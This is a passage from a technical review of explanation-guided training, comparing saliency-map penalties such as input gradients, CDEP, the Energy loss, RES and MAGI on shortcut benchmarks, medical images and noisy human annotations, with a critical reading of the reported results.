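Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Shao and colleagues replace its inverse with the identity matrix, because they mainly want the other factor, which measures how much a small change to a pixel would change the update to the weights. They multiply that factor by the input gradient and penalise the square of the product in marked regions. A pixel there therefore adds to the penalty only if it affects both the output and the weight update.

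In the paper's mask, a 1 is meant to discourage the use of a feature, a −1 to encourage it, and a 0 to do neither. But the paper's formula squares the mask together with the saliency, so it penalises a −1 exactly like a 1.

Shao and colleagues tested the method on photographs of horses and dogs, where a photographer's tag often reveals that the animal is a horse, and on images of leaf tissue, where a network had learned to use the background. They measured accuracy after scrambling the regions that the annotator had marked as irrelevant, and again after scrambling everything else. A network that relies on the right evidence should be accurate in the first test and inaccurate in the second.

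| Training | Horses and dogs: irrelevant part scrambled | Horses and dogs: rest scrambled | Leaves: irrelevant part scrambled | Leaves: rest scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71% | 74% | 50% | 70% |
| Input gradients (2017) | 81% | 65% | 54% | 54% |
| Influence functions | 84% | 76% | 62% | 51% |

On the leaves, the influence penalty clearly did better. Shao and colleagues also prefer it on the horses and dogs, because its 84% is the highest in that column. But when the animals were scrambled and the tags left intact, the network trained with it still scored 76%, slightly more than with no penalty. The 2017 penalty reduced that score to 65%, so it seems to have done more to stop the network from using the tag.

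Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, wanted to avoid second derivatives. Their penalty, CDEP, uses contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen group of pixels through the network and splits the class scores at every layer into two parts. One part, $\beta$, is the group's contribution. The other contains everything else. The explanation loss is the distance between the contribution of each group $G$ and a target $t_G$, which is 0 for an irrelevant group:

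$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_G \big|\beta(x_G) - t_G\big|$$

The split happens during the forward pass, so ordinary backpropagation can train on it. CDEP needs only a little more memory than normal training, whereas Rieger and colleagues found that even simple gradient penalties more than double memory use. Freezing the network's early layers and training only the last ones saves more time.

Because CDEP scores groups of pixels, it can penalise a pixel on its own without penalising combinations of pixels. Rieger and colleagues used this on ColorMNIST, another set of digits with misleading colours. A single pixel can show colour but not shape, so they penalised randomly chosen single pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is still low for an easy task. The 2017 penalty left accuracy at 0.2%.

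Rieger and colleagues also trained on photographs of skin lesions, where about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contain a coloured patch. A program found the patches by looking for segments unlike the usual colour of light skin. On test images without patches, the area under the curve was 0.87 for ordinary training, 0.89 for CDEP and 0.75 for the 2017 penalty. Leaving out the training images with patches gave 0.88. The 2017 penalty's poor result may come from its settings, because memory limits forced them to use small batches and a low learning rate, and kept them from trying more settings.

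### An independent comparison

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared these penalties on Decoy MNIST and a version with pictures of clothing, with five runs each. They also tested both a penalty on Grad-CAM maps and HINT, which rewards Grad-CAM saliency in relevant regions instead of penalising it elsewhere. As a control, they repeated training with arbitrary masks, which should neither help nor hurt.

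| Method | Test accuracy, digits | Test accuracy, clothing | Change on digits with arbitrary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 78.9% | 58.3% | |
| Input gradients (2017) | 98.8% | 89.4% | +3.3 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | −4.2 |
| Influence functions | 99.1% | 87.6% | −22.1 |
| Contextual decomposition | 97.1% | 76.7% | +17.8 |
| HINT (reward) | 96.6% | 58.2% | +4.1 |

The oldest penalty did as well as its successors. The last column is more worrying for contextual decomposition, which gained 17.8 points on the digits with arbitrary masks, almost as much as the 18.2 it gained with correct ones. Most of its benefit here apparently did not depend on where the annotators marked the evidence. By contrast, training with the influence penalty collapsed when the masks were wrong, and even with correct masks Friedrich and colleagues had to cap the loss to stop the gradients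 from exploding.

HINT's failure on the clothing data is weak evidence that rewarding a network for using relevant regions doesn't stop it from also using a shortcut. HINT gained 21 points on the same data when the masks covered only part of the relevant region, so the failure may have more to do with its settings.

On skin lesions, none of the methods improved on ordinary training's accuracy of 88.4%. The 2017 penalty scored 88.1%, which suggests that its collapse in the earlier comparison was not inherent to the method. After training with a penalty on the coloured patches, the saliency maps also highlighted the dark corners of the photographs, a possible second shortcut that nobody had marked.

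### Penalising the share of saliency outside a region

A different way to deal with scale is to penalise a fraction of the total saliency. In the gull picture, 6 of the 8 units of raw saliency lie outside the head, so the share outside the relevant region is 0.75. The water holds 4 units, or a share of 0.5. The Energy loss of Rao and colleagues is the energy share with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{Energy}} = -\frac{\sum_r F_r S_r^+}{\sum_r S_r^+}$$

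The share of positive saliency outside the mask equals the Energy loss plus 1, so the two have the same gradients. The Energy loss is lowest when all positive saliency lies inside the mask, however it is spread there, so a network that uses only a bird's beak gets the same loss as one that uses the whole bird.

Either type of penalty can apply to the regions annotators marked as irrelevant or to everything they did not mark as relevant. The table shows the four combinations for the raw gull map. A positive gradient means that training pushes that region's saliency down.

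| Penalty | Value | Head | Wing | Water | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared saliency on the water | 16 | 0 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Squared saliency outside the head | 18 | 0 | +2 | +8 | +2 |
| Share on the water | 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Share outside the head | 0.75 | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

Only the squared penalty on the water has no effect on the other regions. Penalizing the water's share of total saliency also encourages saliency on the sky, exactly as much as on the head, because an increase in either lowers that share. Penalizing the share outside the head doesn't encourage saliency on the sky, but it pushes saliency down as strongly on the wing as on the water, even though the water has four times as much.

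Which regions to penalize depends on what the annotators know. A penalty on regions marked as irrelevant blocks only the shortcuts that someone has noticed, and can leave others, such as the dark corners in the skin photographs. A penalty on everything outside the regions marked as relevant also blocks unknown shortcuts, but it penalizes the model for using any relevant evidence that the annotator forgot to mark.

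If the relevant mask is complete, the broader penalty also gives the network much more information. On Ross and colleagues' small coloured images, penalising every pixel except the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without annotations. Penalising only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, because the network still had to learn the other rule.

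### Share penalties on chest X-rays

The two chest X-ray studies from 2026 penalise the share of the strongest saliency that falls outside a radiologist's box. Both are by the same two researchers and use VinDr-CXR, a public collection of annotated X-rays.

*Explanation-Aware Learning* trained separate DenseNet-121 models for each of seven findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. It mainly tested which number Grad-CAM should explain. The options were the raw score for "disease" and the difference between the scores or probabilities for "disease" and "no disease", which was used unchanged, as an absolute value or squared. With four values of $\lambda$ and a baseline without an explanation loss, this made 224 models.

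The median accuracy hardly changed as $\lambda$ rose from 0.25 to 1, but the mean fell slightly and the results became more spread out, so a strong penalty hurt some models. The energy share rose steadily with $\lambda$. The share of the strongest saliency inside the boxes fell, which is strange because that share is one minus the explanation loss, so putting more weight on the loss increased that loss on test images. The hard threshold in the formula, which gives almost no gradient, may be part of the reason.

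The study concludes that score differences give better maps than probability differences, and that the squared score difference is the most consistent. This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics. All six difference measures are functions of one number, the gap between the two scores. The Grad-CAM map for any such function is the map for the gap multiplied by one factor across the whole image, and min-max scaling removes that factor if it is positive. The six normalised maps should therefore be identical for every image that the network correctly classifies as diseased. The differences must come from misclassified images, where the absolute and squared versions reverse the sign of the map, from numerical problems when a probability is very close to 0 or 1, or from chance.

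*Learning from the Right Regions* moved to a single network that detects 14 abnormalities at once. It averaged the penalties within each abnormality and then across abnormalities, so that common findings don't dominate. It trained on 12,000 images and tested on 1,500, using one convolutional network (EfficientNet-B1) and three transformers. Micro-F1 combines precision and recall over all decisions pooled, and mean average precision measures how well the network ranks images for each abnormality. The table reports both metrics without the explanation loss and with it at $\lambda = 1$.

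| Network | Energy share, λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | Micro-F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

Most of the rise in the energy share came at the weakest setting, $\lambda = 0.1$. The rise is so large and consistent that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Classification scores improved for three networks and fell slightly for ViT-B/32, but these changes are less certain because the study trained each of its 44 configurations only once. Most of the changes in micro-F1 are no bigger than the 0.02 to 0.04 by which it varied between positive values of $\lambda$. The 0.069 gain in mean average precision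 for ViT-B/16 looks more substantial, but it also comes from a single pair of runs.

The penalty worked least well for findings much smaller than one cell of the Grad-CAM grid, such as thickened patches of the lung's lining. In some images of enlarged hearts, Swin-B's saliency spread onto the black padding added to make the image square. The study measured localisation with the same Grad-CAM maps it trained on, so its results show that the maps were better placed but not what the networks rely on.

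### Penalising only the decisive regions

All of these penalties apply to every annotated image, even when the network already relies on the right evidence. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, intervene only when the most important evidence is in the wrong place. They also replace the gradient with a search for a small part of the image that is enough for the network to make its prediction. The search divides the image into 50 pieces and selects them one at a time, each time choosing the piece that adds most to those already selected. It stops when the selected pieces alone give a confidence above 0.8 or when it has selected ten.

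Let $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ be the pieces in the order of selection and $U$ the score that measures how well a set of pieces supports the prediction. The loss has two parts:

$$L_{\text{dev}} = U(v_1)\cdot \mathbf{1}[v_1 \text{ off-target}], \qquad L_{\text{red}} = \sum_{r\ge 2}\max(0,\, \Delta_r - \gamma)\cdot \mathbf{1}[v_r \text{ off-target}]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if a piece overlaps too little with the human mask and 0 otherwise. $\Delta_r$ is the amount that piece $r$ adds to the score, and $\gamma$ is a tolerance. Suppose the water comes first and alone gives "waterbird" a score of 0.8. The first part of the loss is then 0.8, and training reduces it by lowering that score. If the head comes first instead, the first part is zero, and the water is not penalized as long as it adds no more than $\gamma$ to the score.

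The search is slow, so Chen and colleagues run it only every tenth training step. They apply the penalty only to images that the network classifies correctly with confidence above 0.75, and train on the prediction loss alone for the rest. This targets correct predictions that rely on the wrong evidence, and avoids interfering while the network is still learning to classify an image.

They tested the method on two datasets of everyday photographs with object masks. The last two columns give the percentage of images in which the most important evidence lies on the object.

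| Collection and network | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, 2017 penalty | Accuracy, Chen and colleagues | Evidence on object, no penalty | Evidence on object, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 60.8 | 60.3 | 65.5 | 52.3 | 56.5 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 51.5 | 53.7 | 56.9 | 43.6 | 54.6 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.9 | 62.4 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 | 70.0 | 77.1 |
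| ImageNet-S, ViT | 67.1 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 84.5 | 86.7 |

Accuracy rose by about five points in three of the six cases and by less than two in the others. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet-S, an older penalty on Grad-CAM maps came within 0.2 points of the new method. The figures for evidence on the object are biased towards the new method, because Chen and colleagues measured them with the same search they used in training, while the competing methods were trained on different kinds of map. The accuracy figures don't have this bias, but Chen and colleagues report no measure of spread between runs for them.

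The first part of the loss accounted for most of the accuracy gain with CLIP on Saliency-Bench. With ViT, the second part added 3.3 points and the first added 2.1. The loss also makes training slower. One pass through the Saliency-Bench data took 7 minutes 50 seconds instead of 43 seconds with CLIP, but less than twice the usual time with ResNet-101.

The same idea applies to models that produce actions instead of labels. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned AgentCPM-GUI, a multimodal language model that reads a phone screenshot and an instruction, writes a short line of reasoning and taps a point on the screen. The human annotation is the box around the correct button. For this model, they used a search designed for generated text to find the parts of the screen that support the reasoning and the tap together. They ran the search at every fifth step.

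On a dataset of 936 single-tap Android tasks, the model tapped inside the right box in 84.61% of test cases after ordinary fine-tuning and 89.23% after fine-tuning with the penalty. The share of cases with the main evidence on the button rose from 81.53% to 86.15%. Ordinary fine-tuning already teaches the model where to tap, so the penalty had to add something beyond the button's location. All four percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 tasks, which would make the gain only three more correct taps.

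## Handling imprecise, incomplete and conflicting annotations

The losses described so far treat a person's marks as correct. But a hurried annotator may cut off the gull's beak or miss a second bird, and two annotators may disagree about the wing. Training on such masks can push saliency away from good evidence.

### The faults that RES addresses

Gao and colleagues designed RES, the framework that introduced the signed mask, to correct for three faults in annotations. First, boundaries can be rough, as in the wildflower photograph, where the annotator's line cuts off a strip of petals along the edge. Second, annotations can be incomplete, as with the flower that the annotator missed. Third, marks are yes-or-no while saliency is continuous, so even a perfectly drawn mask has no suitable value for a petal that matters a little.

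The RES loss compares the scaled map $\hat S$ with the marks in two ways:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \max\Big(0,\ \big\|[\tanh(\gamma(\hat S - a)) - H]\cdot \mathbf{1}[H \neq 0]\big\| - \alpha\Big) + d\big(\hat S \cdot \mathbf{1}[H \neq 0],\ h(F,C)\cdot \mathbf{1}[H \neq 0]\big)$$

The first part converts the map to nearly binary values and compares them with the signed mask $H$. The program searches for the threshold $a$ between high and low saliency that fits the most marks, with relevant regions at or above it and irrelevant ones below. A hyperbolic tangent of steepness $\gamma$ maps saliency smoothly to values between −1 and 1 instead of making a hard cut at $a$.

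The tolerance $\alpha$ is the amount of disagreement between the map and the annotation that the loss does not penalize. It comes from the triangle inequality, by which the map's distance from the ideal mask is at least its distance from the annotation minus the annotation's distance from the ideal mask. If $\alpha$ equals the annotators' typical error, the loss penalizes only disagreement beyond that error. That error is unknown, so Gao and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by accuracy on held-out images, which gave 0.001 for one task and 0.01 for the other.

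These tolerances allow for very little annotation error. A mark with the wrong sign changes the difference by 2 in its cell. Even if the program averages over the whole image, a tolerance of 0.001 covers reversed marks on only 0.05% of it. Subtracting a constant also leaves the gradient unchanged, so $\alpha$ has no effect on training until the disagreement falls below $\alpha$. When Gao and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.3 on one task, every setting beat ordinary training, so most of the benefit must come from other parts of the loss.

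The second part of the loss uses a distance $d$ to compare the continuous map with a softened mask $h(F,C)$. RES-G softens the mask with a Gaussian blur. Across a border, marks of 1, 1, 0, 0 might become 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0, so an error in the border's position adds less to the loss. RES-L learns the blur during training, with a single convolutional layer. This lets the target adapt to how loosely people draw, but the target could also drift towards the maps the network already produces. The first part of the loss limits that drift because it still uses the original marks.

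### Applying the loss to the gull

In the image of the gull at sea, the annotator has marked only the head and the water. For this example, we set $a = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 10$, use the absolute difference for $d$, and leave out the blur and the tolerance.

| Region | H | Scaled saliency | After tanh | Difference from H | Difference from 0–1 mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | +1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
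| Wing | 0 | 0.25 | −0.91 | skipped | skipped |
| Water | −1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Sky | 0 | 0.25 | −0.91 | skipped | skipped |

The loss is 3.74. The water has more saliency than the head, so no threshold can separate them with the head above and the water below. The tanh curve in the first part of the loss is almost flat at the water's value, so nearly all of the push to lower the water's saliency comes from the second part.

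Suppose training moves the evidence from the water to the wing, so that the scaled map becomes (0.5, 1, 0.25, 0.25). The loss falls to 1.08, because the indicator $\mathbf{1}[H \neq 0]$ removes the unmarked wing from both parts of the loss. If all unmarked regions had counted as irrelevant, the loss would have been 4.43 both before and after the move, so training would not have favored using the bird. The drawback of the indicator is that moving the evidence to the sky would also have lowered the loss to 1.08.

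The restriction also limits the blur's effect, because a blurred value just outside the drawing enters the loss only if the annotator marked that cell as irrelevant.

### Results with 100 training images

Gao and colleagues tested RES on two tasks with 1,600 images each. The tasks were to classify the gender of people in COCO photographs and to tell natural scenes from urban ones. They used only 100 images for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. The table compares RES with two existing methods, GRADIA and HAICS, using averages over five runs of a ResNet-50. IoU is on a scale of 0 to 100.

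| Training | Gender: accuracy | Gender: IoU | Scenes: accuracy | Scenes: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 68.35% | 13.68 | 93.42% | 38.55 |
| GRADIA | 70.01% | 16.66 | 95.03% | 39.60 |
| HAICS | 69.29% | 17.56 | 94.89% | 41.29 |
| RES-G | 71.33% | 22.97 | 95.91% | 45.97 |
| RES-L | 70.39% | 23.60 | 95.53% | 44.64 |

RES-G classified about 22 more test images correctly than ordinary training on the gender task and about 19 more on the scene task. GRADIA, which does not specifically handle faulty annotations, achieved well over half of that gain on both tasks. The explanation maps improved more clearly. Three people rated them from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 3.79 without an explanation loss, 3.92 with GRADIA, 3.95 with HAICS and 4.40 with RES-G.

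On the scene images, RES mainly made the saliency maps cover more of the regions people had drawn. With RES-L, recall rose from 61% to 88%, while precision fell from 90% to 86%. These scores compare the maps with other human annotations of the same kind, so a network can score higher by matching the annotators' habits, including any mistakes they tend to repeat.

With only 10 or 20 training images on the gender task, GRADIA and HAICS did worse than ordinary training, while RES still did better than it. Gao and colleagues suggest that the older methods overfitted to the faults in the masks. That is plausible, but the experiment varied the number of images, not the quality of the masks. RES also differs from the other methods in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which part of its loss helped. The restriction to marked regions may have had little effect here. With the annotation tool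 that Gao and colleagues describe, people draw only the relevant areas, and if the program treated everything else as irrelevant, there were no unmarked regions to exclude.

### What the generalisation theorem assumes

Gao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained network's expected loss can exceed the best possible one. With high probability, the gap is at most

$$(L_1 + L_2)\,\frac{C_1\|\theta^*\|}{m^{\kappa/2}} + \frac{2C_2}{\sqrt N} + 2\delta$$

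Here $N$ is the number of training images, $m$ grows with the size of the network, $\theta^*$ is the best solution, $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and $\delta$ measures how far training stopped from the minimum. $L_1$ and $L_2$ limit how sharply the prediction loss and explanation loss can change. The proof assumes that some network of the chosen size closely approximates the best solution in both its outputs and its gradients. It also assumes that, for every network under consideration, the average loss on the training images is close to the expected loss and gets closer as $N$ grows.

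The bound has no term for annotation quality. If every annotator had marked the water as relevant, the theorem would still hold, and it would describe how closely training approaches the best network for that bad objective. The bound also does not show that an explanation loss helps, since removing that loss sets $L_2$ to zero and makes the first term smaller.

Some experimental evidence suggests that crude explanations can be useful. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (2023) took them from simple rules written by domain experts, such as a check for the word "delicious" in a restaurant review. The approximate gradient of such a rule indicates which features should matter, so nobody has to annotate individual examples. Training with these noisy gradients beat the alternatives for most sizes of labelled dataset. But the same rule is applied to every example, so its errors may be quite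 unlike those of a person drawing outlines.

### Undecided regions and unannotated images

RES leaves unmarked regions out of the loss. *Visual Attention Prompted Prediction and Learning* instead estimates how relevant they are. The user marks regions as indispensable (+1) or precluded (0), and every other pixel is undecided (−1). In the signed mask, however, −1 means irrelevant and 0 means unmarked, so code written for that mask would treat undecided regions as irrelevant.

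The marks here are part of the model's input and do not appear in an explanation loss. The program makes 5,000 random masks that always show the indispensable pixels, always hide the precluded ones and show each undecided pixel with probability $p = 0.1$. It applies each mask $M_i$ to the image $x$, records the classifier's confidence $f(x \odot M_i)$ in the correct class, and combines the masks into a refined one:

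$$A = \frac{1}{5000\,p}\sum_i f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i$$

For an undecided pixel, $A$ is roughly the classifier's average confidence when that pixel is visible. In the gull picture, the wing would get 0.9 if confidence averaged 90% with the wing visible, and the sky would get 0.6 if it averaged 60% with the sky visible. An indispensable pixel appears in every mask, so dividing by $p$ makes its value ten times the average confidence. As written, the formula therefore makes the head far brighter than any undecided pixel. A refinement replaces the raw confidence with a learned function that can't decrease as confidence rises.

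This method uses the classifier's confidence to fill gaps in the annotations. If the classifier associates open sky with waterbirds, its confidence rises when the sky is visible, and the refined mask keeps the sky unless a person has marked it as precluded.

For images without annotations, the method trains a second network to have similar weights and internal activations to the first. On pancreas scans, the full method classified 92.3% correctly, versus 89.3% when it used the incomplete annotations unrefined. On lung scans, the figures were 69.5% and 67.2%. The comparison with other methods is less reliable because it reuses scores from the RES and MAGI papers even though the network or the data split had changed. The paper also attributes the gain to annotations supplied at prediction time, which the other methods do not use.

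*MEGL* (2024) includes unannotated images in the explanation loss. It averages the human maps of all annotated images and trains the network's maps for the unannotated ones to follow that average. This could work for chest X-rays, where the heart is always in roughly the same place. But a gull can appear anywhere in a picture, so an average over many pictures would probably be a vague patch near the centre.

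### Loose boxes and several readers

A radiologist's box can be incomplete as well as too large, and several boxes may mark the same finding. The two chest X-ray studies, which penalise strong saliency outside the boxes, treat the union of these boxes as a single region. In the test images of *Learning from the Right Regions*, 1,561 pairs of image and finding had 3,647 boxes, an average of about 2.3 per pair.

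Merging all readers' boxes into one region avoids penalising evidence that at least one reader considered relevant. However, one careless reader who draws a huge box removes the penalty from everything inside it. The merged region also does not show whether two boxes mark the same finding or separate ones. The penalty is zero when all the saliency falls in one box, even if the boxes mark separate findings.

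*Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* measured the consequence by counting the boxes in which at least 1% of the pixels had strong saliency. As the explanation loss got stronger, the proportion of such boxes fell, even though the energy share rose. The study describes its loss as robust to noisy annotations but did not test it at different noise levels. Rao and colleagues tested the effect of loose boxes by deliberately enlarging them.

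### Learning how each annotator draws

*MAGI* handles images that have masks from several people, where some masks are missing and nobody recorded who drew which. Alongside the classifier, it trains a generator to imitate each annotator.

1. The program gives each annotator a vector of numbers, random at first, to represent that person's drawing habits.
2. The generator receives the image, a combined mask and one annotator's vector, and produces the mask that this annotator might draw.
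3. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to pair items at the lowest total cost, matches the real masks with the most similar generated ones.
4. The remaining differences within each pair are used to update the generator and the vectors.
5. The explanation loss compares the classifier's saliency map $S$ with all the generated masks $\hat E_u$, including those for annotators who never saw the image:

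$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_u w_u \,\|\hat E_u - S\|_1, \qquad \sum_u w_u = 1$$

The program also learns the weights $w_u$ to give careless annotators less influence, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, because the loss falls whenever weight moves to an annotator who already agrees with the network. Suppose one person marks only the gull's head and another marks both the head and the water. The scaled map (0.5, 0.25, 1, 0.25) differs from the first mask by 2 and from the second by 1. Shifting weight to the second person therefore lowers the loss, even though that person marked the water by mistake.

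The experiments used a ResNet-18 with 100 training images from lung scans and 40 from pancreas scans. The majority mask in the table keeps each pixel that at least half of the annotators marked.

| Training | Pancreas accuracy | Lung accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| One randomly chosen mask | 86.4% | 66.8% |
| Average loss over all masks | 88.9% | 67.1% |
| Majority mask | 88.8% | 67.4% |
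| RES-G | 89.9% | 68.6% |
| MAGI | 90.0% | 69.0% |

MAGI scored highest, but RES-G came within half a point on both datasets without modelling individual annotators. The paper doesn't report how much scores varied between runs. It also gives HAICS and the randomly chosen mask the same scores, to three decimal places, on all five pancreas measures, which suggests a copying error.

The researchers created some of the disagreement between annotators by randomly adding or removing pixels along the edges of the masks, then checked whether MAGI could recover the original shapes. On the lung scans, MAGI's combined masks had a mean squared error of 21.3, compared with 28.3 for a simple majority of the noisy masks. For the pancreas, the errors were 15.0 and 22.3. Averaging is well suited to random errors along an edge. The test provides little evidence of how MAGI handles annotators who disagree over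 which part of the image matters.

### When the disagreement is genuine

People who highlight words in hate speech often disagree for good reasons. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of combining such highlights, using about 20,000 English posts with three annotators each and 7,000 Portuguese comments with two. Agreement on the highlighted words was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

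One of their methods trains a transformer's attention weights, used as the saliency map, to match the highlights. The table shows its results with four kinds of target. Word F1 measures the overlap between the model's selected words and the human highlights.

| Target | English: accuracy | English: word F1 | Portuguese: accuracy | Portuguese: word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words most annotators chose | 69.6% | 0.65 | 90.4% | 0.75 |
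| Words any annotator chose | 67.4% | 0.61 | 89.7% | 0.56 |
| Randomly sampled words | 65.9% | 0.64 | 90.4% | 0.54 |
| Average over annotators | 68.4% | 0.68 | 90.9% | 0.66 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that graded targets generally work better, but their results are mixed. Averaging the highlights gave the best overlap in English, while taking the majority gave the best in Portuguese. Each version used a single random seed, so differences of a point or two in accuracy mean little. Randomly sampled words gave almost the same overlap in English as the majority's words, so small differences in overlap are weak evidence that one way of combining highlights is better than another.

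The averaged version also trained its model on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, while the other three versions used a single label. On the English data, its predicted probabilities were closer to the spread of human opinion, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the highlights.

The label an annotator chooses and the words they highlight can depend on each other. For one English post, two annotators chose "hate speech" and highlighted six and five words, while the third chose "offensive" and highlighted eight. Averaging their highlights mixes evidence for two different labels. Keeping a separate mask for each label, as Rao and colleagues do for photographs with several objects, would avoid this, but the "offensive" mask would then depend on one person's judgement.

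## Comparing losses, layers and annotation budgets

Most researchers who propose a loss test it on their own data, with their own network and annotations, so we can't rank the losses by comparing results across papers. A few studies change one choice at a time and keep the rest of the set-up fixed.

### Four losses on everyday photographs

Rao and colleagues ran such a comparison on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, two collections of photographs that often have several correct labels each. They tested the absolute difference, the cross-entropy loss they credit to HAICS, their version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, and their own Energy loss. The annotations were bounding boxes. The main experiments used three kinds of ResNet-50, each with its own attribution method:

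- For an ordinary network, the saliency of a pixel is its value multiplied by its input gradient.
- For an $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, the saliency map comes from integrated gradients.
- For a B-cos network, whose design makes each class score a sum of contributions from the pixels, those contributions are the saliency map.

They computed the maps at the input, at the final convolutional layer or at one of three layers in between. They started with networks already trained on the task without an explanation loss and fine-tuned each combination of network, layer and loss with three values of $\lambda$.

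This produces many networks with no obvious winner. Suppose one network has an F1 score of 80% and an energy share of 50%, a second has 79% and 70%, and a third has 78% and 65%. The second is better than the third on both measures, so the third can be ruled out. Choosing between the first and second depends on how much accuracy someone would give up for better localisation. Rao and colleagues therefore kept every network that no other network beat across F1, energy share and IoU, a set known as a Pareto front. They drew these sets from all training epochs and all three values of $\lambda$, then compared the fronts of different losses. If one loss has the better front throughout, it is the better choice for those measures, however someone weighs them.

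The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and energy share for all three networks, at both the input and the final layer, and on both datasets. The absolute-difference loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and IoU, with few exceptions. The same pattern held for two other B-cos architectures, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. The cross-entropy loss had only a minor effect on the maps.

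Each winning loss closely resembles the measure on which it won. The Energy loss is the energy share with its sign reversed, and the absolute difference rewards filling the box, which also raises the IoU. Some VOC test images have object outlines as well as boxes, so Rao and colleagues used a third measure, the share of the saliency inside a box that fell on the object itself. The Energy loss did better than the absolute difference on this measure in every configuration, although neither loss used the outlines in training. This favours the Energy loss when the annotations are boxes. The absolute difference makes more sense for tight outlines of regions where all of the content matters.

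Loose boxes widen the gap between the Energy loss and the absolute difference. Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% and tested the networks with the original boxes. Networks trained with the Energy loss hardly changed, while those trained with the absolute difference got steadily worse. If each side of a box grows by half, the box covers 2.25 times its original area, and the absolute difference then penalises low saliency on all the added background. The Energy loss merely stops penalising saliency there. The experiment covers only boxes that are too large. If a box were too small and cut off a gull's head, the Energy loss would penalise saliency on good evidence.

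Some networks improved in both localisation and classification. The best $\mathcal{X}$-DNN results included one with a gain of 7.2 points in energy share and another with a gain of 11.9 points in IoU, each with a gain of 1.4 points in F1. But better localisation generally came with a lower F1. The test photographs have the same typical surroundings as the training photographs, so a network that stops using the surroundings loses clues that would still have helped it classify the test photographs.

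### Which layer to supervise

At the final layer, the explanation losses improved localisation for all three kinds of network. At the input, the result depended much more on the network. The input maps of ordinary networks and $\mathcal{X}$-DNNs are noisy, and their IoU hardly improved. B-cos networks did best, with an energy share of 71.7% at an F1 of 79.4%. The energy share reached at most 55.8% for the ordinary network and 62.3% for the $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, both at an F1 of about 69%.

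Supervising the input layer is also slow, because computing each map requires a backward pass through the whole network. Rao and colleagues applied the loss at a deeper layer of the B-cos network and measured localisation at the input. Using the second of the three intermediate layers made training 1.7 times faster, with similar gains in localisation.

For an ordinary convolutional network, the final layer is the sensible place to start. At that layer, Grad-CAM and the product of activations and gradients give the same map except for Grad-CAM's ReLU, so the choice between them matters little. Someone who needs detailed maps can use a B-cos network and supervise an intermediate layer to save time.

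### Waterbirds with 1% of the images annotated

VOC and COCO can't show whether an explanation loss removes a shortcut, so Rao and colleagues also used Waterbirds-100, where the type of bird matches the background in every training image. They used boxes for a random 1% of the training images. They chose checkpoints on validation images with the same perfect match, so images that break the shortcut couldn't influence the selection. Results are averaged over four runs for the supervised networks and two for the baselines. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the two bird-background combinations missing from training and for the whole test set.

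| Network and supervised layer | Explanation loss | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | None | 43.4 | 37.2 | 68.7 |
| B-cos, input | Absolute difference | 51.1 | 37.0 | 69.5 |
| B-cos, input | Energy | 56.1 | 40.4 | 71.2 |
| Ordinary, final | None | 53.7 | 39.6 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary, final | Absolute difference | 55.4 | 57.1 | 77.8 |
| Ordinary, final | Energy | 60.7 | 56.1 | 78.1 |
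| Ordinary, input | Absolute difference | 51.1 | 46.1 | 73.1 |
| Ordinary, input | Energy | 47.9 | 42.4 | 71.2 |

Rao and colleagues report that the B-cos network's worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the absolute difference. They define the worst group as waterbirds on land, but landbirds on water did worse in these results. The B-cos network's lowest accuracy on any group rose only from 37.2% to 40.4% with the Energy loss and did not improve with the absolute difference. The ordinary network supervised at its final layer improved far more on this measure, from 39.6% to about 55% with either loss. When the loss was applied to its input layer instead, its accuracy on waterbirds on land fell.

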